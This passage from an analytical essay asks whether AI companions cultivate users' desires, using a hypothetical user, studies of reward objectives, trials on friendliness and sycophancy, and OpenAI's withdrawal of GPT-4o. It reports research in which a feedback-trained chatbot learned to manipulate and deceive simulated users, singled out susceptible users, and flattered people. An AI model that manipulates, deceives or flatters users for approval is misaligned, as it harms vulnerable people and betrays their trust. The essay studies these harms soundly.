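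| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Friends | Rules out welcome influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Friends, 6 to 3 | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
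| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Nothing beyond what she would do anyway | Often permits only inaction |

Maximising initial reward gives the answer most people would want for Mara, but that is because her first desires happened to be good. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises his initial reward will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. A user's "initial" desires are also just the ones they had when the developers measured them. If another product had changed Mara's desires before she downloaded the app, her initial desires would favour the app by 90 to 20, and the app would act to preserve them.

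An AI scored by a person's initial desires can even push that person to change. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he became one. An assistant that maximises reward according to his initial desires will persuade him to take up poetry and then keep him writing, however miserable he is.

Natural shifts reward lets people's desires develop as they would have without the AI. But Mara has just moved to a city where she may know nobody, and she might have stopped missing her friends even without the AI. In that case, this objective would take her adapted desires as the standard. It guards against the AI's influence but not against what Elster calls sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't have. Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI to change how her desires develop, which is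 similar to, but stricter than, the penalties some researchers have proposed for shifting preferences. Under that constraint, an AI Portuguese tutor would have to avoid leading its students to love the language.

ParetoUD, an objective devised by Carroll and colleagues, requires a plan to score at least as well as doing nothing by every set of desires the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that no other passing plan beats. Suppose Mara would see her friends if the app did nothing. Inaction then scores 60 by her old desires and 20 by her new ones. Moving even one evening from friends to the app would raise the second score to 27 but lower the first to 57, so the app may not change how she spends her evenings. ParetoUD never leaves Mara worse off than inaction would by any desires she has or could come to have, but it lets the desires she would have after being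 manipulated rule out a plan just as her current ones can.

Some of these objectives resemble what developers already do. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly maximise real-time reward, because users click according to their desires at the time. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to maximising final reward, since the raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Both matches depend on simplifications. Carroll and colleagues prove that each objective can go wrong in some case, but they don't measure how often it does. They also assume that designers know exactly what people want and how their wants will change. Real designers know far less, but they point out that better knowledge wouldn't remove the problem, since it arises even with perfect knowledge.

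### From simulated users to real training

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a chatbot on user feedback teaches it to manipulate and deceive users. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing users. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging simulated therapy clients to abuse drugs and telling simulated customers that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated clients rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop this. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes produced subtler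 manipulation.

The experiment made targeting fairly easy, because the susceptible clients' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. Most of the experiment also concerned desires the users already had. The therapy clients wanted drugs before the chatbot said anything. The part closest to Mara's case involved users who were undecided about, say, trying a first cigarette. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They showed that the incentive exists and that a weak model can learn to act on it, but not that any product had done the same to its customers.

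*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later examined what real training rewards. It tested a preference model, the component that scores a chatbot's answers during training, which had itself been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement, for example by telling her what to do when she asks. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger batches. The share of picked answers that took over the user's judgement changed little as the batches grew. This is less alarming than the 2024 simulation, where training pushed hard in the wrong direction, but training of this kind wouldn't make such answers much rarer either. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers found that their automatic grader was inconsistent.

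### Wanting more and liking less

The best evidence so far that an AI's behaviour can change what people want comes from a randomised trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trial measured wanting, the drive to get more of something, separately from liking, the pleasure it gives. Psychologists distinguish the two because a person can keep wanting something that they enjoy less and less, as a gambler can with a game.

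In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled its friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. At the friendly end, the AI joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if the relationship mattered to it. At the other end, it was formal and cold. The researchers randomly assigned which of five versions each person got, whether they talked about personal matters or British politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

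Over the month, people came to like the friendly versions less even as they wanted them more. After the first conversation, they rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had tired of the friendly versions and partly because others had come to like the cold ones more. Yet people with friendly versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people with cold ones. That sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. They also finished the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their initial inclination. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

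Because participants were randomly assigned to different versions, the AI's manner is the likely cause of these differences. In this report's terms, Kirk and colleagues cultivated a desire for AI companionship in their participants, or at least strengthened it. But the main comparison is between friendly and cold AI rather than between AI and no AI, so part of the gap could come from cold versions putting people off. The researchers also followed 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. A month later, a friendly version had no effect on their interest in AI companionship, and they were less interested in it than the people who had talked to an AI every weekday. This last comparison is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned to talk once or for a month. Another limitation is that the main measure was what people said they intended to do.

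To avoid relying on what participants said, Kirk and colleagues let them spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI when the study ended. Among those who had talked to it over a month, 44% did so, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once. Overall, though, people with friendly versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, because those with the coldest version did so surprisingly often. Some of them felt worse for it.

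Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by how their liking and wanting had changed. The largest group, 45.2%, came to like and want the AI more. But 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that giving people a friendly version instead of a cold one adds about 4 such cases per 100 people (one in 23), so most of the 23% would probably have shown this pattern anyway. The estimate is about 9 per 100 (one in 11) for friendly AI and personal conversations together, compared with neither.

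This result complicates the example of Mara's ten weeks, which used one number for both how much she wanted an evening and how much she got out of it. If her wanting and liking have diverged, she might choose the app as if it were worth 9 but enjoy it as if it were worth 3. A company that counted only return visits would record a success. If it also asked her after each evening how much she had enjoyed it, it would see her ratings fall and have a reason to investigate, without having to tell her that her desires weren't her own. But this check would miss anyone who had come to both want and like the app more, as nearly half of the participants had.

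Moderately friendly versions increased attachment and interest in future companionship the most, more than very friendly versions did. Kirk and colleagues also scored the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that it was increasing. The median 2025 model was somewhat less friendly than the versions that had the strongest effects in the trial. The trend fits the idea that training on users' immediate reactions favours warmth, but developers may also have chosen a warmer style deliberately.

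### Turning to AI instead of people

Mara wants more of the app and less of her friends. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these two desires tend to go together. According to the paper, people usually come across emotional support from AI by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions that she is upset with a colleague, and gets a kinder reply than she expected. She then thinks better of AI as a listener and is more likely to go to it next time. The paper calls this path dependence, because an early choice makes the same choice more likely later.

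Their main evidence is an earlier trial that some of them ran with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. Nobody had told ChatGPT to behave like a companion. At the start and end, participants said whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among people assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. People assigned to impersonal topics hardly changed.

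Because one group discussed impersonal topics, the shift is unlikely to come from a month of chatbot use in general or from anything else going on that month. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, personal conversations similarly raised interest in future AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with political ones. But neither trial shows that anyone stopped confiding in friends. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is self-reported and may not match what people do.

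Their explanation for the shift is also fairly innocent. If a woman assumed that software couldn't be comforting and then found that it could, her preference changed because she learned something, as it does for Elster's farm worker who discovers what city life offers. Such a change needn't be a distortion, even if it leads her away from people. It would be more worrying if the AI had made human company seem worse than it is. *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI* (Mengqi Shi, 2026), a short position paper about lonely older adults, suggests how this could happen. A companion that is always patient and never needs anything in return could become the standard for judging other people, who then seem like hard work. The paper offers no new data on this, and asking people about their preferences before and after using an AI can't distinguish this effect from learning.

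Users of dedicated companion apps also seem to find emotional support without having looked for it. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, and only about 12% gave companionship as a reason for starting. Entertainment and curiosity about the technology were much more common. Chatbot use didn't directly predict loneliness, and the paper describes some users who had gained social confidence and others who risked becoming more isolated. The survey questioned each person only once, so it couldn't show whether anyone's desires had changed or whether lonely users had been lonely before they started.

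### Advice that takes the user's side

An AI that isn't a companion can also draw someone away from her friends. Suppose Mara has argued with a friend and asks a chatbot who was right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much. Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceptive or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

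An exploratory analysis in a 2025 preprint suggests that sycophantic AI answers made people less inclined to make up with someone partly because the answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Participants nevertheless rated these answers as better, trusted the AI more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

The experiments are good evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled which kind of AI people talked to. They show that one conversation changed what people intended to do about one quarrel, measured immediately afterwards. This isn't yet an AI-cultivated desire, which requires sustained influence, and the change might be gone by the next morning. The result is also of little use for judging which participants ought to have apologised. Some users who blame themselves for everything might benefit from hearing that they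 did nothing wrong, but an AI that takes the user's side by default doesn't distinguish them from people who behaved badly.

### Risky conversations and users' approval

Trials can show that AI changes desires under controlled conditions, but not how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked at ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Another AI model read the conversations, so that the researchers didn't have to look at private messages, and rated each for three kinds of risk:

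- Reality distortion: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example if Claude confirms that her neighbours are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion: she hands moral judgements over to Claude, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the answer.
- Action distortion: she lets Claude make choices that express her values, for example by sending a break-up message that it wrote.

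Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs some of the authors, gives the rates as about 1 conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate cases were more common. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The 8% figure isn't comparable with the severe rates because it includes moderate cases and covers only the conversations most like Mara's, which are a small part of what people use Claude for.

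All of these figures measure potential harm, so they include conversations that could distort someone's judgement, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me". In the random sample, they found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%, and no cases of actual value judgement distortion.

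The approval data came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, collected over about a year, in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and they tend to rate conversations that went unusually well or badly. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of reality, value judgement or action distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average for conversations with signs of actual value judgement distortion, which had not turned up in the random sample, and for those with signs of actual action distortion. It was above average for those with signs of actual reality distortion.

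People may like being misled until they notice, but the low ratings partly follow from how the researchers detected the harm. For values and actions, the signs often included an expression of regret, and someone who has just said she regrets a conversation is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. A person whose values had changed without her noticing would express no regret and wouldn't appear in these figures, so there could be many cases even though the researchers found none in the random sample.

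The higher approval of risky conversations is ambiguous too. Most of these users actively asked Claude who was right, what to do and what to write, and they seldom argued with the answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may expose a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If that desire is the users' own, the critics of diagnosis would object to treating it as a symptom. The ratings can't resolve this, because users couldn't compare the conversation they rated with one in which Claude had asked what they thought.

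The study also can't show that anyone's desires changed. It examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow users over time, and it had no comparison group of people who hadn't talked to Claude. It also looked for damage to people's deeper values, as distinct from their preferences about particular things, so its method might never flag Mara's growing preference for evenings with the app. She could spend six months exchanging pleasant messages about her day, rate them all highly, and regret nothing. Any test of authenticity that relies on regret would have trouble with her case.

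## The dilemma stated and tested

Mara has no complaints, so the people who run her companion app will learn nothing from her ratings about whether they ought to worry. Suppose they worry anyway. They have read the feminist critics and don't want to tell a grown woman that her desires aren't her own. They have also read the trials, and they know that a month of friendly conversation can make people want more of it. Their problem can be set out in four premises:

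1. Whoever runs the app must either defer to Mara's desire for its company or discount it.
2. If they defer, they certify whatever desire the app has cultivated, and reward the app for cultivating it.
3. If they discount the desire, a more powerful party decides for Mara that it isn't hers.
4. No available test reliably separates the desires that an AI has cultivated from a person's own.

It follows that they risk a serious error whichever they choose, and may never find out whether they made it.

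The fourth premise needs a correction. A desire can be both cultivated and a person's own, such as a love of Portuguese that someone develops through an AI tutor, and certifying that desire is not a mistake. The argument needs only the claim that no test reliably identifies the desires that come from manipulation. It depends mostly on this claim, because with a reliable test the company could defer to the desires that passed and discount the ones that failed, avoiding both errors.

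The best experiments don't provide such a test. From their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues could estimate how many extra people a friendly AI would cause to want it more while liking it less, but they couldn't identify those people. A company can learn from a trial that its product changes desires on average and still not know whether it changed Mara's.

There are five main ways out, and each denies one of the premises.

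| Way out | Premise denied | What it would mean for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how the desire was formed and whether she endorses it | 4 | Find out whether she would stand by the desire if she knew its history |
| Judge the desire by whether it harms her | 3 | Step in only if the evenings are bad for her, without claiming that the desire isn't hers |
| Judge the influence instead of the desire | 1 | Stop the app from steering her, and make no ruling on what she wants |
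| Have the AI or someone else question the desire | 3 | Raise the matter with her and let her decide |
| Let her act on the desire without treating it as proof | 2 | Keep the app open to her, but stop counting her visits as evidence that it is good for her |

Only the approach based on a desire's history needs a test of whose desire it is. The other four are meant to work without one.

### Do the reasons for caution apply to AI?

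The feminist critics gave reasons to be cautious about overruling oppressed women. Those reasons may not all apply to Mara, because she isn't obviously oppressed and her desires may have been shaped by an app rather than a custom.

Mara has a real stake in the app. If it closed tonight, she would lose her company on most evenings, and her old friends would still live far away. Munn and Weijers (2021), in *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends*, warn that losing a familiar chatbot will greatly distress people without good human friends, at least until they find support elsewhere. This is a prediction based on what users of the companion app Replika write in online groups, not a measurement, but later events bore it out.

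The app may have created some of what Mara stands to lose. If it encouraged her to cancel on her friends, she depends on it more, and closing it would hurt her more. A company could then protect itself from interference by making its users dependent. Seclusion also helped make the women at the shrine near Delhi rely on its income, because it limited their schooling. In both cases, what people stand to lose is a good reason to go slowly and have a replacement ready, but it isn't evidence that the arrangement should continue.

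Mara's knowledge of her own life also counts, though for less than it would in Khader's examples. She knows how tired she is after a day of looking after her parent, and which of her friends would cheer her up. But on Khader's account, oppressed people are good at spotting what is wrong with their circumstances because they feel friction between what they want and what the social order allows. A Pirzada woman who trips into a drain, for example, has a reason to curse the burqa. A companion app that sends Mara kind messages produces very little friction. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) connects these products to a tradition of design that deliberately removes friction to keep people engaged.

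She also sees only one version of the app. Kirk and colleagues needed five versions and about two thousand people to detect how friendliness affects what people want, and a participant could not have learned this through honest reflection, however long. So Mara can speak with authority about what she would lose and what else she could do with her evenings, but she is a poor judge of why she wants the app.

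Khader worries that overruling oppressed people strengthens the belief that they judge badly, but this worry applies to some chatbot restrictions more than others. Chatbot users as a group are not habitually overruled, and an app that closes at ten for everyone doesn't single anyone out. A restriction only on isolated, disabled or elderly users would be different. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, describe a housebound person for whom having an AI friend means not having to explain again why she can't travel. If a company treated her attachment as suspect because she is housebound, it would be inferring from her bad circumstances that she has a weaker right to run her own life, which is the inference Khader rejects.

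Selling the app to the housebound woman can stigmatise her too. Muldoon and Parke argue that companion companies define their users mainly by what they lack socially, and present loneliness as a problem each customer can solve with a purchase. They say this draws attention away from causes such as the decline of public services. So letting her use the app without interference doesn't guarantee that she is treated with respect.

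If Mara objects to a new limit on the app, her objection is still information, but the app may have influenced it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, Kellogg (2025) collected posts in *Bluesky Thread* that show a more literal version of this worry. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages begging him to bring it back, and someone replied that the scary thing was that it hadn't.

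Neither of them offered evidence, and who wrote the words matters less than it seems to, since people ask chatbots to word letters that they mean. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which Replika users felt guilty about abandoning their companions, some of which reportedly said they were hurt or afraid. Such a user may fight a shutdown more for the companion's sake than her own, because of a belief the companion encouraged.

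A company can avoid part of the dilemma by listening to what people say, and not just to how strongly they say it. If Mara says that talking to the app helps her sleep after a bad night with her parent, the company can look into whether that is true and what else might help. It learns much less from the intensity of her protest, because a manipulative product would produce intense protest.

### When the one who defers is the one who profits

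The two debates may differ more deeply in where the desire came from. A government that defers to a veiled woman had no part in making her want the veil, whereas a company that defers to Mara may be accepting a desire that it produced and now makes money from. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox, because the makers of companion apps can profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. They limit the claim to dedicated companion apps because they think the makers of general chatbots have different financial incentives.

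A feminist can reply that patriarchy also has beneficiaries who shape desires. The Deferential Wife's husband gets to live where his job is. He may have spent years praising her for putting him first, and if he now says he has no right to overrule her, he is deferring to a desire he helped create.

The reply seems right, and it means AI is not unique in this respect. It also shows a limit of the critics' argument. Narayan and Khader were mostly addressing states, development agencies and feminists from elsewhere, and they urged caution largely because such outsiders fail to see important things and can do damage. Narayan's case against forced unveiling doesn't justify a husband in taking his wife's deference at face value. A company that makes AI companions and cites the feminist critics in its defence is in the husband's position. A regulator considering a ban is much closer to the outsiders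 the critics had in mind, and should take their warnings seriously.

Some differences of degree remain between a husband and a provider. Unlike a husband, a provider can test five versions of a companion on two thousand users and keep the one that works best. It can also rewrite the companion overnight without having to answer for the change within the relationship. The company that cultivated Mara's desire can also discount it.

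### Is there anything wrong with wanting an AI friend?

More simply, some people would discount Mara's desire because they think an AI can't be a friend, so anyone who prefers its company must be confused. Munn and Weijers disagree. Their definition of friendship requires only that most interactions are rewarding and that each party has positive intentions towards the other. They set aside Aristotle's ideal of friendship between virtuous people because it would exclude nearly everyone, including two children who like playing together.

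Munn and Weijers don't think friendship requires feelings either. A person with depersonalisation disorder may feel no affection but still know that she values her friends and act accordingly, and the two count these as real friendships. An AI could qualify in the same way if its developers gave it the user's wellbeing as a goal. Munn and Weijers argue that inequality between humans and AIs doesn't rule out friendship, since people with severe intellectual disabilities have real friendships with people without such disabilities. They answer the objection that AI would displace better friends by arguing that human friends can also be false or foster dependence. They find no objection in principle to friendship with AI and no duty to discourage it, and they think losing such a friend would be a significant harm.

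If they are right, Mara's wish for an AI friend isn't in itself a sign that something has gone wrong with her. It is less clear whether her app is a friend by their definition. They infer that people find chatbots rewarding because some have kept paying for one for years. That inference is risky if people's desire for something can grow while they enjoy it less.

The condition about intentions is harder to meet. Munn and Weijers say that a con artist who befriends someone to exploit her isn't her friend, even if he feels bad about it. An app whose developers tuned it to keep Mara online may be in the same position, however kind its messages are. In *Captive friends*, Weijers (2025) has since questioned whether an AI that can't leave the relationship can be a friend at all. Munn and Weijers also value AI friendships only to the extent that they don't replace or deter more valuable ones, and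 it's unclear whether Mara's does. So their argument defends the kind of friendship she wants but leaves open whether this app provides it.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI faced a version of this decision with real users. It had released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users' choices had helped shape the model. Researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the ones they preferred, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. People at the company credited the model with big jumps in daily use.

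In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people too much. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the company had given more weight to measures of user satisfaction. Those measures are the kind of reward premise 2 describes. The episode doesn't show that any particular user's fondness for GPT-4o came from manipulation, since people also prefer answers because they are better.

On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's release notes, which listed GPT-4o among several older models it was retiring. OpenAI presented the change as an upgrade, though it later also counted a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements.

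Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the removal. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One person called it a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. About 27% expressed a personal attachment. One user had a companion named Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another expressed premise 3 by comparing OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child really wants. Only 31 posts used words such as "forced", but 52% of those demanded rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language.

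Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag up to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. (An AI model sorted the posts, and a post could count under two headings.) These figures make it hard to treat the protest only as grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests that research on attachment supports reading it as a grief reaction, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But many users said that the new model did the job worse, which could be checked. Their reasons still needed an answer, even though they may have had other motives as well.

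Neither collection represents ChatGPT's users in general. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and people who were glad GPT-4o was gone had little reason to use the hashtag. How people talk about a loss also varies. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, found attachment language in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English ones.

Within days OpenAI gave way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The model came back only for subscribers, so people who wanted their companion back had to pay $20 a month (Windows Central, *It Makes Me Uneasy*). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

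Altman also published a longer statement, which he described as his current thinking and not official policy. He called the sudden removal a mistake and said that OpenAI would mostly "treat adult users like adults", but that this would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". He worried about people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudges them, without their knowing, away from their long-term wellbeing.

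Altman was fairly optimistic about solving this dilemma, partly because ChatGPT can ask users how they are doing with their short- and long-term goals. But a user whom ChatGPT had nudged would answer based on the goals she has now, which the nudging may have changed, and she would be giving her answer to the same system that nudged her.

The company next tried a more selective approach. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. GPT-4o remained available for other uses, but the switch overrode people's choice in the conversations that many of them cared about most. It was also based on the topic, which doesn't show where a user's desire came from.

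On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said this was because newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to the Journal's sources, another reason was that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models.

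### What each side would say about it

A defender of deference would say that removing GPT-4o in August wrongly discounted the desires of many users. She could point to Brandon Estrella, who told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. She could also cite OpenAI, which said that it learned more about how people used the model after restoring it, and that their feedback shaped its successors. The company would have missed this if it had dismissed the protest as a symptom of the model's influence.

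She would be unimpressed by the 0.1%. Only subscribers could use GPT-4o by then, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted it. Even 0.1% could be 100,000 people or several hundred thousand. She would also complain that OpenAI gave only about two weeks' notice. Neowin's *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash* reported that the company had promised plenty of notice after the August protests. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued for several months' notice, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

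People attached to this particular model also had little to replace it with. Some tried to rebuild their companions through the API, OpenAI's service for software developers. But Wu reports that on 17 February the company also withdrew the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024.

A defender of intervention would say that the protest was what one should expect if training on users' preferences had worked too well. On his view, OpenAI's real error was bringing the model back, because the company thereby certified the attachment and then charged for it. He would also point to people outside the protest. By February 2026, OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. One mother alleged that GPT-4o had coached her son towards suicide.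 The Human Line Project, a support group, had compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and said that most involved GPT-4o.

This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o was the default model for well over a year and most cases would probably have involved it even if it was no more dangerous than other models. Estrella's story has a similar gap, since nobody knows what would have happened to him without GPT-4o. Both sides have serious individual cases but no measure of how common they are.

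Even good estimates of how many users' desires came from manipulation would not have settled what OpenAI should do, because it was making one decision for everybody, and either option would misjudge some users' desires. Suppose that of every 100 people who wanted GPT-4o back, 70 had a desire that was their own and 30 had one that came from manipulation. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Removing the model wrongly discounts the desires of the 70, while restoring it and taking everyone's word wrongly certifies those of the 30.

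The final retirement also shows that premise 3 doesn't fit every refusal. OpenAI's published reasons were about usage and better products, and didn't imply that anyone's desire was not her own. On those reasons alone the retirement wasn't paternalistic, although it could still have set aside desires that were people's own. The reason the Journal reported is at least partly paternalistic, since some of the people OpenAI wanted to protect also wanted the model. Users had most cause to contest that reason. If OpenAI had published it with its evidence, users could have said where it was wrong about them, and some might have agreed that it described them.

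A defender of deference and a defender of intervention could agree on giving more notice, at least to users in no immediate danger. The defender of deference gives up nothing by agreeing, and the defender of intervention gets time to wean people off a product he thinks is bad for them. Munn and Weijers recommended much the same in 2021, along with clear statements of risk at the start and information about grief support at the end.

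### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Something similar happened at Replika in 2023. After a decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, the company removed erotic role-play from its companions. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) reports that users with romantic attachments were devastated, and that the reaction was strong enough that Replika posted suicide prevention information. Lai cites a study in which users equated the change with their companion's death.

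The Garante and Replika had both identified children as the vulnerable group. Adults therefore lost the feature largely for children's sake, which isn't paternalism towards the adults, and no one needed to decide whether the adults' desires were their own. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* objects that this way of thinking overlooks how anyone can be vulnerable in the wrong circumstances. The adults' reaction supports the objection, since a measure meant to protect children seriously distressed people nobody had considered.

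Replika later restored erotic role-play for customers who had come to rely on it, whereas OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. Reliance is a better condition than a subscription because it protects the people with the most to lose, and if the company keeps the feature from new users, it creates no new attachments of the same kind. But existing users remain under the same influence as before. Companies also learn that they will have a good argument for lifting a restriction if their users become reliant enough.

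## Asking how a desire was formed and whether the person endorses it

OpenAI and the makers of Replika acted without finding out which of their users' desires were the users' own. Procedural accounts of autonomy suggest ways to find out. Someone using them has to judge whether the person stands by the desire, or would if she knew more about it, but not whether it is good to want an AI friend.

To apply these tests to Mara, suppose the app did steer her. Its six o'clock messages were warm when she cancelled plans and cool when she mentioned a friend, and she hasn't noticed the pattern. When people ask, she says she used to exhaust herself keeping up with everyone and is glad she now needs less company.

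### Wanting to want it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires for things from their desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt called the latter a second-order volition. Teaching notes from Pomona College on his 1971 essay describe an unwilling addict, who doesn't have the will he wants, and a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt later argued that a desire counts as a person's own only if they identify with it wholeheartedly.

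This test depends only on what Mara wants now and what she thinks about wanting it. She wants to spend her evenings with the app, is glad she wants to, and has no wish to be different, so the desire counts as hers. The test seems respectful because Mara is the only judge.

It is less clear what identifying with a desire involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it only means acknowledging that one has the desire, an addict can do that. If it means approving of the desire, the test excludes too much, because people disapprove of many traits that are obviously theirs.

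Marilyn Friedman's example of an obedient wife raises a worse problem. Colburn (2011) uses it in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* against Gerald Dworkin's theory of autonomy, which is similar to Frankfurt's. The wife doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has learned to value obedience and wishes she had no disobedient desires. If her higher-order desires determine which desires are her own, the reluctance isn't really hers, although it looks like the part of her that her upbringing didn't change. Similarly, Mara might sometimes long to ring an old friend and then wish she had outgrown needing people. If she learned from the app to see that longing as a weakness, Frankfurt's test would certify the desire the app cultivated and discount the longing it hadn't removed.

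Frankfurt wrote that someone who lacks free will may feel the lack when he realises that the harmony between his desires is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". But Mara can't realise this unless she finds out about the messages.

### Learning where it came from

John Christman's test takes the person's history into account. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the version that Christman published in 1991, which has three conditions:

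1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In a later version, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it arose. She is alienated from it in this sense if she judges it negatively or reacts to it with a negative emotion.

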